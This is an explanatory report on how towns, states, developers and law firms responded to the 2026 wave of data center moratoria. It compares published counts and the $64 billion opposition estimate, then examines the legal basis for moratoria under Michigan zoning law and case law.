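# How developers and law firms responded to the 2026 data center moratoria

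## The February 2026 moratoria and the first responses to them

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt that a government places on accepting or approving applications to build data centers. American towns, cities and counties adopted very few in any month before 2026, but well over a hundred a month by June 2026. Most last six to twelve months, according to Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a public tracker of local moratoria, and they are usually meant to give officials time to study the effects and write permanent rules. When a moratorium begins, a developer may have already spent money on land and engineering, and residents may have heard of the project only weeks earlier. Officials must then write rules for a kind of building that their zoning codes often do not mention.

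### Data centers and the permissions they need

A data center houses the computers that store and process digital data. Data centers range from an IT closet in an office to a stand-alone "hyperscale" facility, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A hyperscale data center is a very large facility for a cloud or AI company, usually drawing tens to hundreds of megawatts (MW) of power or more. Meta's project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is an extreme case, with an expected capacity of 5,000 MW, or 5 gigawatts (GW), according to *Pausing Progress?*, an article from ACEC, a trade association of engineering firms. The public broadcaster WKAR (2026) reported that a project in Saline Township, Michigan, would use as much power as 1.1 million homes, or about a quarter of the current load of DTE, the local utility.

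The legal threshold for a hyperscale data center varies by jurisdiction. New York set it at 50 MW, Maine's legislature at 20 MW, and the voters of Trenton, Ohio, at 25 MW. A 30 MW building could therefore proceed under New York's rule but not under the other two.

Local permission usually comes in stages. A zoning ordinance divides a community into districts and lists the uses that each district allows by right and those that need case-by-case review. If data centers are on neither list, the developer asks the elected council or board to rezone the land, which moves it into another district, or to change the ordinance's text. Both are legislative decisions, and elected members have wide discretion to refuse. If data centers are on the list for review, the developer applies for a special land use permit (New Orleans and many other places call it a conditional use), and a planning commission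 or board judges the proposal against standards on matters such as noise and traffic. Reviewers of the site plan, which shows the buildings, setbacks, drainage and screening, have much less freedom because their job is mainly to check the drawings against existing rules.

Trenton went through most of this sequence. The city amended its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). According to the developer, Prologis, the city began approving plans for the company's 250 MW project that September and issued a zoning certificate in December, formally confirming that the land could be used for a data center. A neighbor appealed the site plan approval in April 2026 and lost in June.

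A town controls only part of what a project needs. State agencies issue many of the environmental permits, and a utility or grid operator decides when the site gets power. State governments that wanted to slow construction in 2026 used those other controls.

A moratorium stops every application of a given kind until a set end date, without deciding any of them on its merits. When a council denies a rezoning, it refuses one particular site after considering it, and the next applicant can still try. Morton (2026), in *The Rack Report*, a newsletter from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes how grassroots campaigns in Arizona helped bring about unanimous denials by city councils, while residents of Georgia counties pushed for pauses on all new approvals.

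A ban, unlike a moratorium, has no end date. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a ban, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) by the law firm McGuireWoods. Headlines often call moratoria bans. WTOP's *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year* (2026) describes a moratorium, though the wording is understandable because council members said openly that they meant the pause to end in a ban.

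### The votes of January and February 2026

The New Orleans moratorium is part of the February wave, although the city council voted for it a few days earlier, on Wednesday, January 28, 2026. MS Solar Grid Data had proposed a data center in New Orleans East, close to many homes, and the council called a special meeting shortly after the news broke. WWNO's *New Orleans City Council bans data center development for a year* (2026) reports that the council voted 6–0 for a one-year halt. The city code did not define data centers, so a developer could have applied to open one as an office with a lot of computers. "To ban data centers, you have to define them," Council President JP Morrell said, according to Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban* (2026).

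The council passed two motions. The first directed the City Planning Commission to consider how to define data centers, where to allow them and what standards to apply. The second concerned an interim zoning district, a temporary classification that would stop licenses and approvals for data centers citywide for a year, as the New Orleans City Council (2026) announced that day. Hours after the meeting, the developer withdrew the project's zoning permit. The company said it would build in another parish, according to WRNO's *New Orleans City Council Bans Development Of Data Centers* (2026), and supporters of the project complained that the council had voted against jobs.

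Some opponents of the project were also dissatisfied. The Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, or DSCEJ (2026), called the vote a small victory and warned that a moratorium was not a solution. The chair of the Sierra Club's Delta Chapter, Angelle Bradford Rosenberg, asked why the council did not simply ban data centers, and feared that defining them would open a back door to approving them. Morrell told her there was no back door, and the exchange turned into a shouting match.

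Sources give different dates for this moratorium. The council says its second motion directed the planning commission to study creating the interim district. Bommarito's *Louisiana Moratoria*, the tracker's state page, lists the measure as enacted on January 28 but also as pending, with one 180-day extension available. Mckendry (2026), in *New Orleans council proposes ban on large data centers*, says that the council adopted temporary citywide restrictions in August, and Axios' *New Orleans to consider data centers' future within city* (2026) puts the moratorium's expiry in the middle of 2027. Most likely, the January vote imposed a hold and started the process, and the council adopted the interim district itself in the summer. If so, a developer who counted twelve months from January 28 would have expected the moratorium to end about half a year too early.

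In December the council proposed rules to replace the pause. They would ban data centers larger than 80,000 square feet, a stricter cap than the 100,000 that planning staff had recommended. Meta's Richland Parish project, by comparison, would cover about 10 million. Smaller data centers would need at least four public meetings and could not be built within 500 feet of residentially zoned land. Mckendry gives December 10 as the date of the committee hearing, with a full council vote to follow. The pause was indeed leading toward a ban on large facilities, but Bradford Rosenberg also had a point, since the proposal leaves smaller ones a slow route to approval.

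Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a moratorium on February 11, after a public hearing and comments from more than two dozen people. It covers data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mining in the county's unincorporated areas. Chatham County (2026) announced that the moratorium will last until February 11, 2027, or until the county adopts new zoning rules, whichever comes first. The county also said that planning staff will use the time to study the impacts, review other governments' rules, draft definitions and performance standards, and take public input. A developer with a project in the county sued in state court in April, according to Dixon (2026), in *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* also includes the moratorium that the city of Eagan, Minnesota, adopted on February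 17.

Michigan had by far the most of these early moratoria. By February 27, WKAR had confirmed active ones in at least 25 communities, and most of those it named were townships. The oldest dated from June 2025, but the pattern became hard to miss in February. According to Bridge Michigan, state lawmakers narrowly voted in late 2024 to exempt data center developers from state sales and use tax if they invest at least $250 million, employ 30 people and meet some other requirements. Local governments still decided whether to host a project, and more than 1,300 jurisdictions in the state hold zoning authority, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

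Many of these townships acted before receiving any application. Hayes Township, just north of Charlevoix, passed a 180-day moratorium on February 9, although no data center developer had approached it (Keenan-Kurgan, 2026). By June 29, at least 52 Michigan communities had enacted pauses, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026).

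### Three early responses and the interests behind them

The law firm Liskow & Lewis published *Data Centers Are the New Industrial Neighbors* in the same week as the New Orleans vote. The firm argues that data centers now face the same litigation risks as refineries and chemical plants, beginning with nuisance claims by neighbors, and that developers should prepare for those suits while still seeking zoning approval. The article is written for the companies that neighbors would sue, and it ends by naming one of the firm's attorneys as a contact.

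Varnum, a law firm with a practice in Michigan, followed on February 19 with *Michigan's Data Center Moment* (2026). The firm tells developers that a moratorium is "not necessarily a dead end", because Michigan law limits how a municipality may adopt or extend one, and urges them to settle their strategy early. Varnum says it advises data center developers, owners and investors.

Both pieces are client alerts, which firms publish free to inform existing clients and attract new ones. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a follow-up to the firm's earlier alert, is another example. An alert can be right about the law and still be slanted, because a firm selling advice has reason to make a problem look serious but manageable with counsel. A township attorney who reads Varnum's alert will learn where a moratorium is open to challenge but little about how to draft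 a sound one.

In *Data Centers Need More Than Permits, They Need Public Trust*, an opinion piece for the trade outlet Broadband Breakfast, Monica Sanders argues that developers and officials lose communities' trust by giving them opaque information and unenforceable promises. The article is undated, so it may have appeared before or after the February votes. It cites the estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. Sanders is a law professor who teaches as an adjunct at Georgetown and founded The Undivide Project. She has a cause, which she calls digital justice, and a forthcoming book about it, but she is not advertising for clients.

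The people who supply the numbers have interests as well. Michael Bommarito, who built the moratorium tracker, also wrote a guide for residents facing a data center proposal. Data Center Watch, which follows local opposition, sells reports on the political risks of these projects. Brad Tietz warned that a moratorium signals to the industry that a place may be wrong for a multibillion-dollar investment, and his group, the Data Center Coalition, represents companies that make such investments.

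### Where the wave stood at the end of 2026

Local governments adopted 8 new data center moratoria in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026, according to Bommarito's data, which Davis and Olson (2026) charted for Axios in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by early August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, and that most of these measures were pauses rather than outright bans.

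More large cities took up moratoria. Charlotte voted for one on June 8, and Milwaukee's council unanimously approved one on October 13 (Jannene, 2026, *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*). Memphis, where Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has driven a data center boom, rejected a one-year pause that month and chose a shorter one (CBS News, *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*). Salt Lake City's council added a temporary ban to its November 17 agenda the afternoon before the meeting (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026, *Salt Lake City slips in last-minute proposal to temporarily ban data centers*), so developers would have had about a day's notice.

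State governments were slower. Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on facilities above 20 MW in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers declined to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. New York then became the first state to impose a moratorium. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order halting new projects that need more than 50 MW while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The order pauses certain state environmental permits, so it can stop a project that a town would welcome. In early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

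Texas halted new data center connections to the electric grid until an audit was complete. It did not restrict building permits, so its pause differed from New York's, although accounts of state pauses sometimes group the two. A Texas developer could have every local approval and still not know when power would be available. Davis and Olson describe the effect as months of added delay.

On November 3, voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Giella, citing the election reference site Ballotpedia, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted development or expressed opposition to it, and rejected 13 that would have helped projects proceed. The votes therefore created at most 27 new binding limits, and probably fewer, since a measure expressing opposition may not be binding. The results are weak evidence about the country as a whole, because data centers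 were contentious enough in these places to reach a ballot. They still matter a great deal to developers there. In Trenton, about 80% of voters backed a charter amendment prohibiting data centers above 25 MW, a tenth of what Prologis had planned, and the company sued nine days after the election.

The moratoria had not stopped construction nationally. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected the industry to add more than 50 GW of capacity in 2027, nearly half of it already in an advanced stage of construction. It estimated that New York's order had delayed just under 1 GW. A moratorium can still severely harm an individual project.

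### Why the totals differ

Published totals of local restrictions vary about fivefold. The table compares the figures from the tracker, Axios and McGuireWoods with two others. One is from Chang (2026), *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* provides the other, a count by the news site Heatmap.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it counts | Total |
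|---|---|---|---|
| *Moratorium Nation* | April | Moratoria on data centers, crypto mining, solar, wind and batteries | 222 |
| Chang | June 30 | Temporary and permanent data center bans or moratoria since 2023 | Over 300 |
| McGuireWoods | August | Local governments with outright bans or restrictions | Over 100 |
| Georgetown Climate Center | August 12 | Local laws that ban or restrict data centers | Over 530 |
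| Davis and Olson | October 31 | Local moratoria | Over 300 |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from what each source includes. Heatmap's figure includes laws that restrict data centers without pausing them, while the April tracker includes pauses unrelated to data centers. Some sources count laws and others count governments, which produces different totals when a single county adopts a pause, extends it and then replaces it.

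The date of a count matters nearly as much. In *Moratorium Nation*, the working paper behind the tracker, Bommarito (2026) warns that governments were adopting, extending and replacing moratoria almost weekly. They adopted 173 in June alone, so the "more than 300" that Davis and Olson give for October looks like a safe minimum rather than a full count, and McGuireWoods' "more than 100" looks already out of date in August.

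Running totals also include moratoria that have ended. Hayes Township's 180-day moratorium expired in early August unless its board extended it, but any count of moratoria adopted would still include it. Of the 222 measures in the April tracker, 148 were in force, 24 were pending or proposed, and 50 had expired or been replaced. The 148 is the closest figure to the number of places closed to data center applications at one time, but it includes places that had paused only solar farms.

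## What the $64 billion estimate counts

Sanders uses a widely quoted estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion in data center projects. The figure comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The estimate cannot include the effects of the 2026 moratoria because the research for it ended in March 2025, three months before the oldest of the Michigan moratoria that WKAR confirmed began. Data Center Watch attributes none of the 16 setbacks on its list to a moratorium.

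### How Data Center Watch built the figure

Data Center Watch is a research project of the firm 10a Labs. For the report containing the $64 billion estimate, its researchers examined the 28 states where the largest American cloud companies had data centers above 50 MW in planning or development. They searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements for signs of opposition, and built a database of the activists and officials involved. They found 142 groups opposing data centers, 42 of them in Virginia. They warn that some of their figures are estimates and may change.

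The estimate uses a broad definition of opposition, which includes campaigns against the power lines and power plants a data center would need, and lobbying for taxes or rules aimed at the industry. It counts Starwood Capital's Plaza 500 project in Fairfax County, Virginia, as delayed even though the county board gave the project initial approval in September 2024. By then, neighbors had turned to fighting the substation and transmission lines that would supply it.

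A project counts as blocked when local authorities deny its permits or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts as delayed when something has disrupted its original schedule and the developer is still seeking approval. The disruption can be a longer regulatory review, a temporary denial, a lawsuit, or opposition that makes the developer change or postpone the plan. A blocked project becomes a delayed one if the developer revives it. If the developer instead proposes something similar at a different site nearby, the proposal counts as a separate project and the original stays blocked.

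A delayed project adds its full value to the total, whether it is five months late or may never open. A $1 billion data center that opens a year late costs its developer a year of revenue, extra interest and perhaps a redesign, which is a serious loss but far less than $1 billion. The total therefore shows how much proposed investment ran into trouble, not how much money was lost.

The $64 billion estimate does not isolate the effect of local opposition. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since utility capacity, infrastructure, incentives and the wider market also affect whether a project goes ahead. Its one-line summary of the report omits that warning and attributes the whole $64 billion to local opposition. Causes are hard to separate even in a single case. Fortune (2026) described a scrapped 250 MW project whose developer cited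 zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings, and either the zoning changes or the opposition could explain the cancellation.

### Rebuilding the total from the list

Anyone can check the $64 billion estimate, because the report lists every project and gives a value for most of them. The table shows each project's status in March 2025.

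| Project | Value | Category | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract, Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | $14 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew it in May 2024 |
| Diode Ventures, Peculiar, Missouri | $1.5 billion | Blocked | City removed data centers from its zoning ordinance |
| Provident, Chesterton, Indiana | $1.3 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew after public forums |
| DC Blox, Henrico County, Virginia | $500 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew, then returned with a smaller plan |
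| Headwaters, Catlett Station, Virginia | $400 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew before a planning hearing |
| Roundhouse, Cascade Locks, Oregon | $100 million | Blocked | Port authority dropped it after voters recalled two officials |
| Digital Gateway, Prince William County, Virginia | $24.7 billion | Delayed | Activist groups were fighting it in court |
| Culpeper Acquisitions, Culpeper County, Virginia | $12 billion | Delayed | Planning commission voted no; developer asked the county board to wait |
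| Amazon, King George County, Virginia | $6 billion | Delayed | New county board voted to renegotiate the agreement |
| Province Group, Midlothian, Virginia | $3 billion | Delayed | County approved it 3–2 in October 2024 |
| Rock Creek, Fort Worth, Texas | $750 million | Delayed | City council approved the zoning in September 2024 |
| Starwood, Fairfax County, Virginia | $165 million | Delayed | State decision on power lines was pending |
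| GI Partners, Santa Clara, California | $79 million | Delayed | City council approved it, about five months late |
| Amazon, Warrenton, Virginia | Undisclosed | Delayed | Court order stalled it for at least a year |
| Provident, Burns Harbor, Indiana | Undisclosed | Delayed | Developer withdrew to revise the plan |
| Amazon, Manassas, Virginia | Undisclosed | Delayed | County postponed the hearing twice |

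The six blocked projects total $17.8 billion, and the seven delayed projects with a stated value total about $46.7 billion. Together they come to roughly $64.5 billion, which matches the estimate. The individual values vary in quality. The $79 million for Santa Clara is what GI Partners paid for the property, not the cost of building a data center there. Amazon paid $39 million for its land in Warrenton, but the estimate lists that project's value as undisclosed. These sums are too small to change the total much, but they show that the estimate uses whatever figure was public.

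Two projects make up 60% of the total: Digital Gateway, a data center complex planned by QTS and Compass, and Tract's project in Arizona. The other 14 come to about $25.8 billion. Digital Gateway alone is worth almost as much as those 14 combined and accounts for more than a third of the total.

Tract's project is the harder of the two to classify. The company withdrew its $14 billion plan after residents pressed local authorities to refuse the rezoning, objecting to the buildings' height, the noise and the strain on local resources. Three months later, after talking to the authorities and winning the mayor's support, it announced a similar project near the airport in the Buckeye area. The first plan still counts as blocked because the new site is a different one. That is fair to the residents, who did keep the buildings away from their homes, but misleading as a measure of lost investment,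 since the developer moved its project elsewhere. Without Tract, the blocked total falls from $17.8 billion to $3.8 billion.

The researchers seem to have misclassified one project by their own definition. DC Blox withdrew a plan for up to 195,000 square feet in Henrico County in November 2024, then in February 2025 announced a 65,000-square-foot building on the same site, farther from the houses and on land that needed no rezoning. By the report's definition, a revived project is delayed, but this one is listed as blocked. Reclassifying it as delayed would not change the total.

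Some of the delays were also nearly over, so a project listed as delayed was not necessarily in danger. Fort Worth's council had approved the zoning for Rock Creek two months after an advisory commission voted against it, although the developer still needed approval of its site plan. Powhatan County had approved the $3 billion Midlothian project, which stayed on the list partly because a new substation might give opponents another chance to fight it.

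Nine of the 16 projects, accounting for nearly three-quarters of the dollar total, are in Virginia, and none is in Michigan. The list is useful for understanding rezoning fights in Virginia, which has an unusually large data center industry. A Michigan township or developer can learn from individual cases but can't use the total to estimate their own risk.

The list is more reliable as a record of which projects opponents stopped. It contains one blocked project from 2023 and five from 2024. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) reports that the news site Heatmap, which keeps its own count, found two cancellations due to local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The two counts are close for 2023 and 2024, and most of the 2025 increase came after the research for the $64 billion estimate had ended.

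### The later totals and why they should not be added

Four newer totals have appeared since. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* gives $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025, and its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives at least $156 billion for the whole year. Its *Q1 2026* gives about $130 billion across at least 75 projects for the first quarter of 2026. The latest total, published in September, is $68 billion across 45 projects for the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

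The five figures add up to $516 billion, but that total counts some amounts twice. The $156 billion for 2025 includes the second quarter, which has its own figure, and the first quarter, which the original $64 billion also covers. Figures for separate quarters may overlap too, because a project can be delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next, or stay delayed through both. Only project-level data would show how often that happens, and Data Center Watch sells those data for 2026.

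Journalists add the quarterly figures together anyway. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists a press headline about nearly $200 billion worth of projects, which is about the sum of the first two quarters of 2026. Other headlines leave out the word "delayed". The title of Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, shortens "blocked or delayed" to "blocked". The same change would have raised the original report's blocked total from $17.8 billion to $64 billion.

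The dollar totals are also a poor guide to the trend, because they can fall while opposition spreads to more projects. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) puts the number of projects in the second quarter of 2025 at 20 and their combined value at a slightly lower $96 billion. A year later, the number of projects had more than doubled to 45, but their combined value had fallen by about 30%. The average value per project fell from nearly $5 billion to about $1.5 billion.

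The 2025 figures have the same problem. If the second quarter accounts for $98 billion of the year's $156 billion, only $58 billion is left for the other three quarters, including the two that Data Center Watch calls a turning point. A few very large projects in the spring probably explain this, but the annual figure counts only projects with a publicly disclosed value, and the researchers may have revised the second-quarter figure.

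### Newer counts of canceled projects

A second, unrelated $64 billion estimate appeared in November 2026. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 data center projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. Both the dollar value and the number of projects happen to match those in the 2025 report, so it is worth checking which estimate a source is citing.

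Relae's measure is stricter because it excludes projects that are only delayed. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects it counts and stopped another four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The closest equivalent in the older report is the $17.8 billion of blocked projects. Johnson gives Relae's running total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion.

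Heatmap's number for the same quarter is twice as high. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that developers canceled at least $260 billion of investment in the first nine months of the year after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. It also finds that about half of the projects that faced local backlash in 2026 were canceled. The dollar figures are probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, and fewer do so at the early stage when most failures occur.

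Heatmap presents the $260 billion alongside the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to invest in 2026. The two figures are not comparable, so their ratio does not show that opponents stopped almost a third of the boom. The $800 billion is one year's spending, much of it on sites already under construction, while the $260 billion is the full planned cost of projects that would have taken years to build, some of which might never have been funded.

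### What SemiAnalysis found about moratoria

SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose capacity forecasts appear in the previous section, checks which of the data centers it expects to open still need an approval that a moratorium has suspended. In September 2026 it found roughly 20 GW of planned capacity in areas with local restrictions, of which only 1.5 GW faced delay. Most of the rest was already protected from the new rules or would not need the suspended approval until the pause ended, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026).

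By mid-October the estimate had risen to about 2.3 GW across three projects, or 11% of the 21 GW of capacity in moratorium areas. That is about 6% of the 38 GW that the firm expects will open in the United States in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the moratoria tended to cover land where no one was about to build, suspend a permit that a project already had, or end before a project needed the permit. The estimate leaves out the Texas pause on environmental permits, which is a large omission because Texas is the biggest market.

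*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), earlier work from SemiAnalysis, shows that moratoria can cover places with little or no data center development. Four Indiana counties had enacted moratoria by April 2026, but none had a data center, and SemiAnalysis knew of only early-stage plans there. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide pause, had less than 5 MW planned.

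They mainly criticized a different estimate. Sightline Climate, another research firm, had calculated that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Bloomberg used the data in an April article about shortages of Chinese electrical equipment, and other outlets soon turned it into a claim that half of the year's data centers were delayed or canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction for the top two cloud companies alone. They also argue that most of the missing capacity was never going to open in 2026. For example, one developer had announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images showed no sign of work on it.

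Sightline's own view was milder than the headlines. Its analyst Olivia Wang said in February that data center additions had hit a record in 2025 and were on course to beat it in 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline acknowledged in its report that the unbuilt capacity could still open on time, but only if construction sped up dramatically. The "up to 50%" claim was still circulating in late July, when Patrizio (2026) used it in the headline *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. The claim is poor evidence of local opposition because Sightline compared announced opening dates with visible construction, and a project can be behind schedule for many other reasons.

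### Why the two sets of figures can both be right

Data Center Watch adds up the announced value of projects that met any local opposition. SemiAnalysis counts capacity that should open soon and is likely to be delayed by a moratorium. Opponents can therefore stop tens of billions of dollars' worth of projects in a quarter while the forecast for the following year barely changes.

Most of the difference comes from the stage at which projects fail. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents rarely slow a project that has its financing and equipment, but often defeat a speculative rezoning. Their examples of early-stage losses include Compass's withdrawal in Prince William County. Compass was one of the two developers of Digital Gateway, the largest item in the $64 billion estimate, so that item probably has very little effect on a forecast of near-term capacity.

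An audit of moratoria would leave out the denials and withdrawals that made up 12 of the 16 cancellations in Relae's count. It would also leave out Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. No moratorium applied to the project, but the state received about 7,155 comments on its air permits and ordered a public hearing, and the State Land Office refused to let its gas pipeline cross state land. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power there in 2029, although Oracle had told investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that organized opposition slowed every step. They also blame the developer's plan, which kept emissions just under a legal threshold and relied on a single pipeline that did not yet exist.

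Dollars convert only roughly into gigawatts. In the $64 billion list, DC Blox planned to spend $500 million on 50 MW and Province Group $3 billion on 300 MW, which is $10 billion per gigawatt in both cases. At that price, the $68 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 would be nearly 7 GW, about three times the capacity that SemiAnalysis found moratoria were likely to delay. Differences in the projects' stages and in what blocked or delayed them could easily explain the gap. Building costs may well have changed since 2024, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

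Both publishers sell their data. Data Center Watch charged $2,500 for its report on the second quarter of 2025, and customers have more reason to pay if opposition looks like a growing threat. SemiAnalysis sells its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which tracks more than 5,000 facilities, to cloud companies, chip makers and investors. A finding that moratoria were stopping construction would cast doubt on its forecasts. Knuhtsen and colleagues advertise the model and dismiss its rivals as "vibe-coded". Neither interest makes the numbers wrong, and SemiAnalysis has a reason to be accurate, because its customers would notice before long if the forecast capacity failed to open. The original $64 billion is the only one of these totals that an outsider can easily rebuild project by project, but it is also the oldest.

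### Why 2028 is less secure than 2027

A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, so a project that opponents stop at the rezoning stage in 2026 would probably not have opened before 2028. The losses that Heatmap and Relae counted would therefore barely affect a forecast for 2027. SemiAnalysis treats that year as largely settled because about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 states was already under construction by November 1.

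Barkin and colleagues forecast 62.2 GW of new American capacity for 2028, and builders have not started on most of it. They still think local moratoria have not stopped the buildout, but that the restrictions are now reaching further. The biggest risk to their forecast is the Texas freeze on environmental permits, which began on September 21, because Texas accounts for close to 30% of the 2028 total, or about 18 GW. In October, Oregon also extended an earlier freeze to cover air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

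They wrote before the November 3 elections. They expected a short interruption that some projects could absorb if Governor Greg Abbott reopened permitting soon after the state grid operator filed its audit, due on December 10. His challenger, Gina Hinojosa, wanted to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new rules, which could extend the freeze to eight months or close to a year. Khanna (2026), in *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, reports that Democrats then won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or rein in data centers.

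The longer freeze is now more likely, unless Abbott reopens permitting before he leaves office. Texas will not necessarily lose 18 GW in 2028, because the amount delayed depends on which permits each project still needs. Barkin and colleagues expect most developers to cope with stricter conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades or changing a cooling design, as long as the state is still issuing approvals.

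## Testing whether a Michigan moratorium is lawful

Michigan led the early wave of moratoria but has no statute written specifically for them. Whether one is valid depends on what legal authority the community relied on, how it adopted the moratorium, and what reasons and end date it gave. It also depends on whether the moratorium excludes a land use that state law protects, and how far the developer's project had progressed. Even a reasonable moratorium can be struck down if it was adopted improperly. In 2018 a federal judge voided a Michigan township's moratorium on wind farms on that ground, without deciding whether it was reasonable.

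### Where the power to pause comes from

Michigan's townships and cities have only the zoning power that the state legislature grants them, and the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act has set the terms since 2006. Section 404 of the Act (MCL 125.3404) covers interim zoning ordinances, which are temporary zoning laws that apply while a community writes permanent ones.

Section 404 of the *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) sets out a quick procedure for adopting interim zoning rules. The elected board or council tells its zoning commission to recommend rules by a set date. A township's commission must first send its draft to a county-level body, which checks it against the zoning of neighboring communities. The draft counts as approved 15 days after it reaches the elected body, and a majority of that body's members can then put it into effect immediately. An interim ordinance lasts up to one year,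 and the community can renew it by resolution for up to two more.

*What Are Zoning Moratoriums?*, by the law firm Dalton and Tomich, treats section 404 as the legal basis for data center moratoria and three years as the maximum length. But the section applies only while a community prepares "an initial zoning ordinance". A township that adds data center rules to an existing zoning ordinance is amending it rather than preparing its first.

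The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a similar use of interim zoning in *Lake Township v. Sytsma* (1970). Lake Township had a full zoning ordinance that allowed trailer parks. In 1967 it passed an interim ordinance prohibiting them, after a couple of landowners had bought a site and spent more than $2,000 on surveys, plans, roads and wells. The court held that a community could use the interim procedure only before and during the preparation of a permanent ordinance. It was interpreting an older statute that did not contain the word "initial", so the argument is, if anything, stronger today. Section 404 probably helps a township that is leaving county zoning to write its own code, but not most of the others.

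Those others have to rely on general powers. MSU Extension, the Michigan State University outreach service that trains local officials in planning and zoning, identifies two possible sources of authority in *Caution*. One is the police power, a government's authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. The other is section 201 of the Zoning Enabling Act, which lets communities regulate land development by zoning ordinance and so may imply a power to pause it. Because that power is only implied, MSU Extension suggests that communities add a clause expressly authorizing moratoria to their zoning ordinances. The clause could require findings of fact and limit a pause to six months, with one extension of up to six more.

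Courts have mostly accepted that local governments have the power to enact moratoria. MSU Extension's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution* cites a 2002 US Supreme Court decision and several Michigan cases, including one in which judges found nothing wrong with a township's brief halt to sewer connections. The law firm Foster Swift, in *Data Centers Are Coming*, tells its municipal clients that a moratorium is "a legitimate and well-established tool". Even the wind developer that won in 2018 conceded that Michigan communities may enact moratoria. A developer who argues only that a township lacked this power will probably lose.

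### Why a resolution may not be enough

A board can usually pass a resolution at one meeting. Amending a zoning ordinance takes weeks because it requires published notice, a public hearing and a recommendation from the planning commission. A developer could file an application in the meantime, so a worried board might choose a resolution instead.

The risk comes from a doctrine called legislative equivalency, under which only an ordinance can amend, repeal or suspend another ordinance. If the zoning code entitles a developer to have an application considered, and a resolution stops officials from considering it, the resolution has arguably suspended the code.

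The fullest treatment of the question is a wind case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township* (2018). A NextEra subsidiary had proposed 55 turbines, 19 of them in Ellington Township, applied for a special land use permit, and paid $65,000 into an account for the township's consultants. In November 2016 voters replaced four of the five board members, and the new board promptly passed a resolution that stopped all consideration of wind projects for 12 months, with an option to renew.

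Judge Thomas Ludington rejected the township's argument that it had only paused permits and left the zoning ordinance alone. He reasoned that the township had to consider wind turbine applications before the moratorium but not during it, so the pause had temporarily changed the zoning rules. The board could make that change only by following the Zoning Enabling Act, and it admitted that it had not. Ludington added that even if the pause had been an exercise of the police power, a resolution could not suspend an ordinance.

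Both reasons matter to a township attorney. A board that knew only the second might adopt its moratorium as a police-power ordinance without the notice and hearing that the Act requires, and that ordinance would also be void under Ludington's first reason.

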